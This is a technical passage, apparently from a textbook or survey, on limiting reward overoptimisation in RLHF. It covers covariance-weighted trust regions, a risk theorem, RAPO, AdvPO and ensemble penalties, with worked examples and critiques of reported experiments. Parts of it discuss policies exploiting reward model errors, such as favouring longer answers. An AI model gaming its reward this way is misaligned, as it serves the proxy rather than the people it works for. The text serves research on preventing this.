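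A trust region weighted by the reward covariance has a similar form but measures a different kind of error. The matrix C captures only sampling noise. A consistent error in a reward model appears in every sample, so the samples may agree closely, in which case the method will allow a large step in the wrong direction.

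## Measuring distance from the reference policy in units of reward uncertainty

Putting the reward covariance Σ into the distance, instead of the noise in the gradient, gives a trust region that responds to errors in the reward model itself. Let δ = π − π_ref list the changes in probability and let r̂ list the estimated rewards. The estimated gain from the change is r̂ᵀδ, and its variance is δᵀΣδ. The covariance-weighted trust region uses this variance as the squared distance:

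maximise r̂ᵀδ subject to δᵀΣδ ≤ ε

The radius √ε is in points of reward, so a radius of 0.1 allows only policies whose estimated gain has a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points. If the errors on different responses are independent, the squared distance is Σ_y σ²(y) · δ(y)², so the same change in probability adds four times as much to it when the response has four times the variance. Soft-SPIBB's budget earlier limited a similar distance, which sums absolute changes in action probabilities instead of squared ones and weights each by an error bound for that action.

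Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) proposed this limit for RLHF in *Towards Reliable Alignment*. The paper has since become *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, the source of the ensemble of ten heads, with Saha as a third author. In a talk also titled *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Gopalan (2024) showed that ten reward models trained on the same comparisons gave quite different scores to the same answer to a question about who created Superman. Gopalan argued that if chance in training can change a score that much, the policy should not move far in directions where the reward model is uncertain.

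### Why this distance gives the lowest risk

A theorem about underperformance risk supports using this distance. Underperformance risk is the probability that the trained policy is no better than the reference policy under the true reward. Suppose the estimated reward is r̂ = r + e, where r is the true reward and the error e is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance Σ. Engineers choose a symmetric positive definite matrix M and allow any policy whose movement δ from the reference policy satisfies δᵀMδ ≤ ε. If M is the identity matrix, equal changes in probability count equally for all responses. If M is diagonal with entries 1/π_ref, the distance is approximately twice the KL divergence for small movements. The theorem identifies the M that gives the lowest risk.

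The best step within the region is

δ = t · M⁻¹(r̂ − c)

where c is a single number, the same for every response, that makes the changes in probability add up to zero. The radius determines only the length t, provided that the step is short enough to leave every probability above zero.

Let a = M⁻¹(r − c′) be the direction the engineers would choose if they knew the true reward, with c′ again making the entries add up to zero. The true gain of the actual step is δᵀr. Because M is symmetric, swapping r̂ and r leaves the product unchanged, so δᵀr = t · aᵀr̂. The policy therefore underperforms exactly when aᵀr̂ ≤ 0. The estimates for which this holds fill a half-space (all points on one side of a plane), and the risk is the probability that r̂ is in that half-space.

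That probability is easy to calculate, since aᵀr̂ is a weighted sum of normal variables. Its mean is aᵀr and its variance is aᵀΣa, so

risk = Φ( −aᵀr / √(aᵀΣa) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The fraction is the gain in the direction a divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, which in finance is called the Sharpe ratio. The larger it is, the lower the risk.

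The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large the fraction can be. Since the entries of a add up to zero, subtracting a constant from every true reward does not change aᵀr. Writing the product as (Σ^½ a)ᵀ(Σ^−½ (r − c)) then gives

aᵀr ≤ √(aᵀΣa) · z, where z² = (r − c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − c)

and c is the value that makes z smallest. The two sides differ by a factor of cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors in the product. So

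risk = Φ(−z · cos θ)

The value of z depends only on the true rewards and the covariance, so the engineers' choice of distance can change only the angle. The angle is zero when a is proportional to Σ⁻¹(r − c), and setting M = Σ achieves this whatever the true rewards are. No other geometry can have a lower risk, and the engineers need to know only Σ to choose this one.

Neither formula contains the radius. Where the theorem holds, halving the radius, which keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, halves the gains and losses but doesn't change their probabilities.

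### The three-response example with a weighted distance

The earlier example had three equally likely responses with estimated rewards of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2 and variances of 4, 0.25 and 0.25. When Σ has only these variances on its diagonal, the best step is proportional to the score (r̂ − c)/σ². The constant that makes the scores add up to zero is an average of the rewards weighted by 1/σ²:

c = (0.25 × 2.0 + 4 × 1.6 + 4 × 1.2) / 8.25 = 1.418

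The scores are then about 0.15, 0.73 and −0.87. Response 1 has by far the highest estimated reward, but its large variance gives it a small score, so its probability stays near the reference value. A moderate step gives probabilities of 0.353, 0.433 and 0.213 and raises the average true reward from 1.267 to 1.303.

An unweighted step of the same length goes somewhere else entirely:

| Distance | Change in response 1 | Change in response 2 | Change in response 3 | Estimated gain | Standard deviation of the gain | True gain |
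|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | +0.111 | 0 | −0.111 | 0.089 | 0.230 | −0.022 |
| Weighted by variance | +0.020 | +0.100 | −0.120 | 0.056 | 0.088 | +0.036 |

Both policies have a KL divergence of about 0.04 nats from the reference. The unweighted step has a larger estimated gain, but that gain is only 0.39 standard deviations above zero, compared with 0.64 for the weighted step.

These gains come from one particular set of errors. Over all the errors the variances allow, z is 0.60 in this example, so the weighted distance has a risk of Φ(−0.60), or about 27%. The unweighted distance makes an angle of 56 degrees, which raises the risk to Φ(−0.33), or 37%. Because the three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, a KL penalty has the same 37% risk for small steps.

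A risk of 27% is still high because the reward model is not accurate enough for a safe choice on one prompt. The risk falls quickly with more prompts if their errors are independent, because their z² values add up. With ten prompts like this one, it is 3% for the weighted distance and 15% for the unweighted one. If the same error recurs on every prompt, as it would with a reward model that always overrates long answers, the risks stay at 27% and 37%.

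The weighted distance lowers the chance of ending up worse off, but it also gives up some of the gain on uncertain responses that turn out to be good. If the estimate of 2.0 for response 1 had been right, the unweighted step would have gained 0.089 and the weighted step only 0.056.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires a radius small enough that no probability reaches zero. In the example, the probability of response 3 reaches zero at a radius of 0.24 points, where the policy's probabilities are 0.389, 0.611 and 0 and the true reward is 1.367. With a larger radius, the only way to raise the estimated reward is to move probability from response 2 to response 1, whose estimate is higher. At a radius of 0.48, the policy is no better than the reference, and beyond that it is worse. The variances determine the direction of a small step, but they have no effect once the radius is large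 enough for the policy to give response 1 every time, as it would with no limit.

Σ must also include the covariances, because the offsets between ensemble members don't cancel if one keeps only the diagonal. Suppose these offsets add 4 to each variance in the example. The variances become 8, 4.25 and 4.25, so the three responses appear much more alike in their uncertainty. Unless one first centres each member's scores, a distance built from these variances alone has a risk of 35% and loses most of its advantage over the unweighted distance, which has a risk of 37%.

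Whether the errors are normally distributed matters less than whether they are centred on zero. If all ensemble members share a mistake, such as a preference for confident answers, the risk formula understates the danger, and the distance may even make moving towards confident answers look safe.

### Simulated tests with known answers

Banerjee and Gopalan tested the theorem on simulated bandits, problems with a fixed set of options whose rewards are uncertain. The simulation supplies the true rewards and variances, so they could repeat the procedure many times and count the failures. The covariance-weighted distance had a risk of 5–7%, compared with 16–19% for the unweighted distance.

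When all the variances were equal, weighting brought no gain. The formula predicts this, because Σ is then a multiple of the identity matrix and the two distances allow the same directions. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), an intermediate paper by the same group, shows that the benefit grows as the variances differ more. With variances between 3 and 10, ignoring them made the variance in the resulting policy's true reward across repetitions 1.54 times that of the weighted method. With variances between 3 and 100, the ratio was 16.

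The same paper has a three-option example in which the risk falls from 39% to 0.15%. By the formula, those figures would require z to be about 3 and the direction chosen using the unweighted distance to be about 85 degrees from the best direction. An effect this large requires a specially chosen example, in which the worst option is also by far the most uncertain.

With only three ensemble members, as reported earlier, using the estimated variances was worse than ignoring them. This is because the score divides by the variance, so an estimate that is too low does more damage than one that is too high. If the scores from K members are normally distributed and s² is their estimated variance, the average of 1/s² is (K − 1)/(K − 3) times the correct value. This factor is 1.12 for twenty members, 1.29 for ten and 2 for five. For three members the average is infinite, because the three scores for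 a response occasionally agree almost exactly by chance. The method then moves the policy almost entirely towards or away from that response.

Adding a constant to every estimated variance is a simple precaution that stops any score from becoming extremely large. In the example, adding 1 gives variances of 5, 1.25 and 1.25, so the largest is four times the smallest instead of sixteen. The result lies between the weighted and unweighted distances, which seems sensible when the estimates are poor.

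### Long responses and RAPO

The exact constraint works for a small, fixed set of candidate responses, and Banerjee and Gopalan also test it in that setting. It cannot be used when a language model writes long responses freely, because the number of possible responses is enormous and each one has a tiny probability.

Suppose a response has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the reference policy chooses each one from two equally likely options, so there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible responses. A new policy doubles the probability of half of these responses and never produces the others. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.69 nats. If every reward has a variance of 4 and the errors are independent, δᵀΣδ is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, and the standard deviation of the gain is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ points. No practical radius would prevent this change, or almost any other that spreads the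 probability over many responses.

The calculation would be right if the errors were independent, because 10³⁰ separate errors would average out. But real errors are shared across responses. If the reward model overrates long answers and the new policy keeps the longer half, the errors are all in the same direction. It is impossible to write out the covariances between 10³⁰ responses, and a sample of a few dozen gives almost no information about a sum of squared probabilities over all of them.

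RAPO, the method that Banerjee and Gopalan use instead, moves the variance from the constraint to the reward. It trains the policy to maximise

E_π[ (r̂(x, y) − c) / σ²(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the usual KL-penalised objective with the score in place of the reward, so PPO needs no other change. The exact solution follows from the earlier formula:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^((r̂(y) − c) / (β σ²(y))) / Z

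In the three-response example with β = 2, the policy assigns the responses probabilities of 0.340, 0.455 and 0.205. Its true reward is 1.314 at a KL divergence of 0.049 nats, compared with 1.232 for the ordinary KL penalty at almost the same divergence. As β shrinks towards zero, RAPO converges on response 2, which has the highest score. The exact constraint converges on response 1 as its radius grows, so RAPO's replacement for it is safer at large distances in this example.

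For small steps, RAPO changes each probability in proportion to π_ref(y) times the score, whereas the theorem's step has no factor of π_ref. RAPO therefore corresponds to the distance Σ_y σ²(y) δ(y)² / π_ref(y), which combines the KL and covariance geometries. The two steps match when the reference policy is uniform, as in the example. Otherwise the theorem does not guarantee that RAPO has the lowest risk. The extra factor usefully limits increases in the probability of responses that are rare under the reference policy, which preserves qualities that the reward does not measure.

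The constant c is essential because the rewards are divided by different variances. Adding 100 to every reward has no effect under an ordinary KL penalty, but it would here without c. Without c, the example's scores would be 0.5, 6.4 and 4.8, so probability would move to response 3, which has the lowest estimated reward, only because its estimate is precise. After adding 100 to every reward, the scores would be 25.5, 406.4 and 404.8, and the choice would depend almost entirely on the variances.

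One theorem in the 2025 paper contains this mistake. It maximises the average reward while limiting the average of σ² · log(π/π_ref), and gives the solution as π_ref · e^(r̂/(βσ²)), rescaled to add up to one. But requiring the probabilities to add up to one introduces a constant into the derivation, and dividing that constant by σ² gives a different value for each response, so the rescaling cannot absorb it. Weighting the log ratio can also make the penalty negative. In the example, cutting the probability of response 1 from 0.333 to 0.25 and sharing the difference between the other two gives an average of −0.27, which rewards moving away from the uncertain response, whether or not it is a good one. An ordinary KL divergence is never negative, and RAPO's objective does not have this problem.

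RAPO also makes β depend on the scale of the uncertainty estimates, since multiplying all the variances by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. Tuning β can therefore correct for an ensemble whose spread is off by a constant factor, but not for one that is right on average and wrong about which responses are uncertain, so the relative sizes of the variances matter more here than their calibration.

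### Keeping the covariances with a linear reward head

A different approach keeps the full covariance on long responses by describing each response with its features. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, treat the reward as a linear function θᵀφ(y) of the network's last-layer features, as in the Bayesian linear head. Their method, AdvPO, assumes that the true weights lie within an ellipsoid around the estimated ones,

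(θ − θ̂)ᵀ A (θ − θ̂) ≤ b²

where A sums up the features seen in the preference data, and b sets how cautious the method is. AdvPO then trains the policy to do well under the worst weights in the ellipsoid.

Let g be the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of a set of reference responses. Under the worst weights, the gain is

θ̂ᵀg − b · √(gᵀA⁻¹g)

by the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before. If A⁻¹ is the covariance of the weights, the square root is exactly √(δᵀΣδ), the standard deviation of the estimated gain. AdvPO therefore uses the covariance-weighted distance as a penalty, with b as its price, and adds the usual KL penalty. Estimating g requires only the average features of two sets of sampled responses, not the probability of any single response, so the method works for text of any length.

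In the earlier example with two features, clarity and legal content, A was diagonal with entries 26 and 2. A policy that raises the average clarity of its answers by one unit moves √(1/26) = 0.20 from the reference, while one that raises legal content by one unit moves √(1/2) = 0.71. If the policy's responses and the reference responses all have three units of legal content and differ only by one unit of clarity, the distance is still 0.20. A penalty calculated separately for each response would also penalise the policy for the legal content, which it has not added. Zhang and colleagues prove that their penalty is less pessimistic than penalties of this kind.

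One weakness of their matrix A is that it sums the features of single responses instead of the differences between the two responses in each comparison. If both responses in every comparison contain the same amount of legal material, the comparisons provide no information about its value, but it still appears well covered in A. The penalty would then be too small for a policy that learns to add or remove legal material.

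The experiments compared AdvPO with other methods using 7-billion-parameter Llama models, on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 and human labellers together judged the responses, because GPT-4 alone tended to favour answers based on their position.

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogues: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75.0% / 18.0% |
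| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55.0% / 39.0% |
| Same uncertainty, penalised response by response | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67.0% / 30.0% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74.0% / 17.0% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Part of AdvPO's advantage comes from the reference responses, which may be good human-written answers rather than samples from the starting policy. On summaries, where the reference responses were of high quality, AdvPO without them lost to the full method about as heavily as PPO did. PPO with reference responses is therefore a fairer baseline for testing the weighted distance, and AdvPO beat it by 10.5 points on dialogues and 16 on summaries. This supports the covariance-weighted penalty, but the experiment measured average quality, not how often a trained policy falls below its starting point.

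### Small language models, eighty runs each

Measuring underperformance risk for a language model requires training it many times. For each of seven combinations of language model and reward, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a variance-aware version. The variance-aware version, a forerunner of RAPO, multiplied each response's log ratio by σ² but did not yet rescale the reward.

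GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was trained against the mean and variance of the ten-head ensemble, and a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the true reward. For the other six combinations, which did not use an ensemble, engineers asked a chatbot to imagine a diverse population rating the aesthetic value of a text from 1 to 100, and to give a wider range where people would disagree more. The training reward was drawn at random from this range, and the midpoint served as the true reward.

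| Policy and source of the reward | Risk, ordinary PPO | Risk, variance-aware PPO | Mean true reward, ordinary | Mean true reward, variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ensemble | 29% | 5% | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% | 29.21 | 29.25 |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% | 33.09 | 33.06 |
| Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% | 45.97 | 45.98 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% | 28.37 | 28.36 |
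| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% | 32.12 | 32.13 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% | 46.01 | 46.00 |

The variance-aware policies had a lower risk in every row, but their mean true rewards were statistically indistinguishable from those of ordinary PPO. Their true rewards varied less between runs, with the variance on GPT-2 falling from 0.076 to 0.012. This would help a developer who trains once and deploys the result much more than one who can train several policies and test them against fresh human judgements.

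Four of the paper's seven reductions in risk are clearly statistically significant, but the three smallest could easily be due to chance. The paper describes all seven as significant and reports p-values of 0.028, 0.038 and 0.042 for those three. The standard test with 80 runs on each side gives about 0.19, 0.24 and 0.24 instead.

Part of the effect may also come simply from a stronger KL penalty. In the paper, ordinary PPO has a KL coefficient of 1 and the variance-aware version has a coefficient of σ². A response with a 20-point range has a variance of 20²/12, or about 33, so the variance-aware version penalises movement on it about 33 times as heavily. A policy that stays closer to the reference will vary less between runs, even if using the variance has not improved the direction in which it moves. When the researchers narrowed the rating scale for Qwen2.5-0.5B from 1–100 to 1–10, the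 ratio between the two spreads fell from 4.5 to 1.8. They attribute this to the variances becoming more alike, but narrowing the scale also makes all the variances smaller and the penalty weaker. Running ordinary PPO with a coefficient equal to the average σ² would have separated the two explanations.

The GPT-2 runs also measure a different risk from the theorem's. The theorem concerns how often a new reward model, with new errors, would lead to a worse policy. The GPT-2 runs all used the same ensemble, so the reward model's errors were the same every time and the runs differed only through chance in training. In the chatbot experiments, the random draws vary around a correct midpoint, so their noise averages out over repeated draws, unlike the errors of a fixed reward model.

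### Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B

In the current version, Banerjee and Gopalan train two larger models, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, and vary both the radius and the number of ensemble members. Testing several radii is an improvement, because at a single penalty strength a method can look better when it has only moved the policy less. They also test a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty, which lowers the reward of uncertain responses instead.

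The risk of both RAPO and ordinary PPO rises when the ensemble has fewer members. This was expected for RAPO, because noisy variances did harm in the simulations, but PPO never uses the variance. Removing members also makes the mean reward noisier, and both methods depend on that mean, so only the amount by which RAPO's risk rises more than PPO's can be attributed to poor variance estimates.

The theorem doesn't cover these runs, because it assumes a single exact step that leaves every response with some probability. PPO makes many noisy updates to parameters that affect all prompts at once. RAPO also replaces the covariance constraint with a rescaled reward and uses estimated variances. The theorem may still explain why RAPO helps, but it doesn't guarantee a lower risk in these experiments, so evidence of lower risk has to come from their results.

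Those results depend on a weak reward model. The preference data come from AlpacaFarm, a public collection and simulator for research on human feedback, and the heads predict only 58.6% of held-out preferences correctly. People also disagree a lot on this task. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a further human annotator agreed with the majority of three others just 66% of the time, so the heads beat guessing by about half as much as a person does. If the labels contained no noise, an accuracy of 58.6% on pairs would correspond to a z of 0.22. The best possible geometry would then have a risk of 41% on a single prompt, compared with 45% for one at an angle of 56 degrees. The labels are noisy, so the true z is probably higher. Even so, choosing the right geometry helps least when the reward model predicts preferences poorly.

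The gold reward model also comes from AlpacaFarm. AlpacaFarm's human labels cover one set of 10,000 instructions, so the gold model and the heads probably learned from the same comparisons and share the labellers' habits. Dubois and colleagues found that their annotators preferred longer answers, and that PPO made the answers much longer. A policy that exploited this preference would score well under both the gold model and the heads, so the measured risk would be lower than the risk under an independent judgement.

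It is also unclear how many policies the Qwen results are based on. One part of the appendix gives 20 samples, a table gives between 60 and 69, and another part mentions 40 runs. The reported risks do not fit any of these numbers. For example, 0.155 is 93 out of 600, and the other risks in the same set are also multiples of 1/600. Perhaps the researchers counted repeated evaluations of the same policies. With 600 independent policies, a risk of 0.155 has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. With 60 policies the standard error is 4.7 points, and with 20 it is 8.1, enough to hide a difference between methods of the size seen in the simulations.

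The risk also doesn't measure how much a policy gains or loses. It counts a policy that falls 0.001 points short of the reference the same as one that has collapsed, and a slight improvement the same as a large one. When the means are equal, as in the 2025 experiments, a lower risk is an advantage with no apparent drawback. If a method lowers the risk by giving up much of the average gain, whether to use it depends on how harmful a bad policy would be. The risk should therefore be reported together with the distribution of gold rewards, at equal KL divergence and with a new ensemble for each group of runs.

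## Lowering uncertain rewards and keeping the KL penalty

RAPO divides each reward by its variance. A commoner approach lowers the rewards of uncertain responses by subtraction and keeps the ordinary KL penalty, so engineers can keep their PPO or GRPO code and change only the reward it receives. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning an ensemble's scores r₁, …, r_K into that reward:

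- mean: μ = (1/K) Σ_i r_i
- worst case: the lowest of the scores
- uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO): μ − λσ²

Here σ² is the variance of the scores, and λ sets the size of the uncertainty penalty. Suppose four members give a response 3 points and the fifth gives it −1. The mean is 2.2, the minimum is −1, and the mean minus the uncertainty penalty is 0.6 when λ = 0.5.

Taking the mean of the ensemble's rewards reduces random error, but a single member that overrates a response badly enough can still make it look attractive. Taking the minimum avoids this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, and it has no coefficient to tune. However, a single member that underrates a good response can rule it out.

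### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single formula. Let p be a distribution that describes the uncertainty about one response's reward. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/K. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution q that has a lower average reward, but must pay β for every nat of KL divergence between q and p. The response's effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

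min over q of { E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p) }

The rearrangement that gave the optimal policy π* also works here. If q* is proportional to p · e^(−r/β), then

E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p) = β · KL(q ‖ q*) − β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

The first term on the right is zero when q equals q*, so the effective reward is

−β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

Low scores count exponentially more than high ones in this average. As β grows, deviating from p becomes too expensive and the formula approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, E_p[e^(−r/β)] equals e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward is exactly

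μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the uncertainty penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For the five scores above, the exact formula and its normal version give:

| β | Exact formula | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −5.80 |

At β = 0.2, the normal version falls far below −1, the lowest score that any ensemble member gave. The exact formula can never fall below the lowest score. However, a small ensemble often contains none of the low scores that matter most, so the exact formula overstates the effective reward on average, and at small β a single outlier can dominate the result. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the normal version for ensembles of the usual size.

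They also propose using the KL penalty's own β to set λ, leaving one fewer coefficient to tune. This seems doubtful in practice. Coste and colleagues' best PPO runs with an uncertainty penalty used a β of 0.01, so the rule would give λ = 50, but the λ values they describe were between 0.1 and 0.5. With λ = 50, a variance of 1 would lower a reward by 50 points. The rule also makes the variance matter more as engineers relax the KL penalty. The exponent in the optimal policy becomes μ/β − σ²/(2β²), so at small β the policy favours the most certain response, almost regardless of its score. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. They report no experiments, so their formula explains the form of the penalty better than its size.

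Uncertainty alone also doesn't imply that the reward should be lower. The same paper shows that a standard Bayesian treatment, which averages e^(r/β) over p instead of introducing an adversary, gives μ + σ²/(2β), a bonus for uncertainty. And if μ were the correct average given all the evidence, a policy's expected true reward would depend only on μ, so subtracting an uncertainty penalty from μ would lower it. One good reason to subtract is that a bad policy may do more harm than an equally good one does good. The other, an empirical claim about reward models, is that the scores of uncertain responses may tend to be too high once training has searched for high scores.

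### A penalty that moves the centre of the trust region

With the uncertainty penalty in place of the plain reward, the formula for the optimal policy becomes

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^((μ(y) − λσ²(y))/β) / Z

The uncertainty penalty thus limits movement by a different amount for each response. Splitting the exponential gives a factor e^(−λσ²/β) that can be grouped with π_ref, so the result is the same as using an ordinary KL penalty with a different reference policy, in which uncertain responses are less likely. The trust region is still defined by KL divergence, but it is centred on this new reference policy.

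In the three-response example, the estimated rewards are 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2, and the variances are 4, 0.25 and 0.25. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the new centre gives the responses probabilities of 0.07, 0.46 and 0.46 instead of one third each. The penalised rewards are 0, 1.475 and 1.075. The optimal policy lowers the probability of response 1, the most uncertain, from 0.33 to 0.12.

This policy has a KL divergence of 0.14 nats from the original reference policy. The table compares it with policies at the same divergence that use an ordinary KL penalty or the variance-weighted distance. The last three columns give the average true reward if response 1 is really worth 1.0, 2.0 or 3.0 points and the other two estimates are correct.

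| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Reward if 1.0 | Reward if 2.0 | Reward if 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.267 | 1.600 | 1.933 |
| KL penalty | 0.567 | 0.288 | 0.146 | 1.202 | 1.768 | 2.335 |
| Variance-weighted distance | 0.369 | 0.513 | 0.117 | 1.331 | 1.701 | 2.070 |
| Uncertainty penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.527 | 0.353 | 1.387 | 1.507 | 1.628 |

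The uncertainty penalty does best if response 1 is bad. If response 1 is good, the penalised policy gets a reward of 1.628, well below the reference policy's 1.933. It also does worse than the reference policy if response 1's true reward equals the reward model's estimate. If the estimates and variances are correct, the penalised policy has a 58% chance of being worse than the reference.

The variance-weighted distance limits both increases and decreases in an uncertain response's probability, because either change is a bet on an unreliable score. The uncertainty penalty limits only increases. It rewards the policy for giving an uncertain response less often than the reference policy does. This is also a bet, but it protects against the risk, already present in the reference policy, that the response is worse than estimated. If response 1 were worth −2, two standard deviations below its estimate,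 the reference policy would average 0.27 and the penalised policy 1.03.

With a smaller λ, the policy can be slightly better than the reference policy whether response 1 is worth 1.0 or 3.0. At λ = 0.16, response 1 keeps a probability of 0.33, while response 2 rises to 0.40. The average true reward is then 1.295 if response 1 is worth 1.0 and 1.953 if it is worth 3.0. So λ affects the direction of movement as well as its length, and the right value depends on how the variances compare with the differences in reward.

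Offsets between ensemble members affect the minimum and the uncertainty penalty differently. In the earlier table of five members, some members scored both responses higher than others did, and the mean difference between the responses was 1.0. Member 5 gave both responses their lowest scores, so taking the minimum gives member 5's difference of 1.2, which is slightly less cautious than the mean. Under the uncertainty penalty, an independent offset adds the same amount to every variance, and this amount cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The cancellation is only approximate in a small ensemble, and with λ = 0.5 the difference in that table becomes 1.16. Centring each member's scores first avoids both problems.

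### AdvPO: one worst case for the whole policy

The rules above find a worst case separately for each response. This can be too pessimistic, because the worst cases for two responses may contradict each other. AdvPO, introduced in the previous section, instead looks for a single set of weights θ for the reward model's final layer that is worst for the policy as a whole, within an ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ̂. The matrix A sets the shape of the ellipsoid and b its size. The policy's estimated advantage over the reference responses is θᵀg, where g is the difference between their average features. The shift in θ that lowers this fastest for its length, as measured with A, is proportional to −A⁻¹g. Extending the shift to the edge of the ellipsoid gives the worst weights:

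θ_worst = θ̂ − b · A⁻¹g / √(gᵀA⁻¹g)

Multiplying by g gives the penalised gain from the previous section. In training, each response y receives the reward θ_worstᵀφ(y), where φ(y) is its feature vector.

In the example with clarity and legal content, suppose b = 1 and the policy has added one unit of legal content on average. Each unit of legal content in a response then lowers its reward by 0.71 points. If the policy had instead removed legal content, each unit would raise the reward by 0.71 points. AdvPO therefore resists movement in both directions, like the variance-weighted distance but unlike UWO.

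Zhang and colleagues prove that penalizing the average change, as AdvPO does, is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. Their proof uses the triangle inequality, which implies that the length of an average is at most the average of the lengths. Suppose the policy adds a unit of legal content on half the prompts and removes one on the other half. The average change is zero, so AdvPO applies no penalty, whereas separate penalties would average 0.71 points. If the reward is linear in the features, AdvPO is right, because overrating legal content raises the estimated reward on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the others.

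The proof that the true weights lie in the ellipsoid assumes an infinitely wide network, and b depends on quantities that are hard to calculate. Zhang and colleagues therefore tuned b² over the values 1, 5, 10 and 15, looking for one that kept uncertainty from rising late in training without restricting the policy too much.

The first test of AdvPO used a 13-billion-parameter gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained with 30% of its labels reversed, and no KL penalty. The gold reward rose and then fell under PPO, but under AdvPO it stayed high and the policy remained close to its starting point. The tests with human preferences included a KL penalty (β = 0.05). Against an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models with an uncertainty penalty, AdvPO won on 43.0% of dialogues and lost on 30.5%, and it won on 77% of summaries and lost on 20%. Part of this lead must come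 from AdvPO's larger reward model, which had 7 billion parameters.

The human preference win rates are weaker evidence than they appear because they come from only 200 dialogues and 100 summaries. A simple sign test of AdvPO's lead over PPO with reference responses, the fairest baseline, gives p-values of about 0.06 on dialogues and 0.10 on summaries, or about 0.01 when the two are pooled. The researchers also selected the final policies differently. For PPO, they took the checkpoint with the highest learned reward on validation prompts, which overoptimisation can inflate. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty was not rising continuously. Some of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from stopping at a better time, which PPO could also have done with the same uncertainty estimate.

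### Gains with small reward models and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues report the strongest results for simple aggregation. They followed the design of Gao's group, using open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model 7 billion, and most of the learned reward models only 44 million. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Each ensemble usually had five members. Because human labellers often disagree, they ran the main comparisons both with the gold model's labels and with 25% of those labels reversed at random. They used only the noisy labels when testing different KL penalties, model sizes, dataset sizes and ensemble sizes.

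In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules did better than a single reward model. The final gold reward improved by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, while the minimum and the uncertainty penalty did not.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward across members or applying the uncertainty penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. This is the main evidence for combining the two penalties. The uncertainty penalty handles many of the errors on which members disagree, so the KL penalty can be much weaker.

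A β of 0.01 would hardly restrain a policy that reached its optimum. At that value, a reward lead of 0.1 points multiplies a response's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000. The runs lasted 3,000 PPO steps and probably ended far from the optimum, so the length of training also limited how far the policy moved. The results do not show that the same combination would remain safe in a much longer run.

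The ensemble's variance helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance on the policy's responses grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean reward, but by only about 20% with an uncertainty penalty of λ = 0.1. Training on the mean led the policy towards responses on which the ensemble members disagreed.

The minimum and the uncertainty penalty also beat a single reward model when the reward models were larger, with 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. Both methods helped at every dataset size tested. Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth helped little. The uncertainty penalty worked with a wide range of λ, which suggests that it does not need precise variances in this setting.

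### Separating the uncertainty penalty from the KL penalty

Zhai and colleagues give another reason to use both penalties. For each response that the policy samples, the usual KL term subtracts β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] from the reward. If the policy gives a response half as often as the reference policy does, the logarithm is −0.69, so the term adds 0.69β to the reward. The KL term may therefore fail to penalize a poor response that the reward model overrates when the policy first samples it. It lowers the reward only once the policy gives the response more often than the reference policy does. An uncertainty penalty applies from the first sample, provided the ensemble members disagree about the response.

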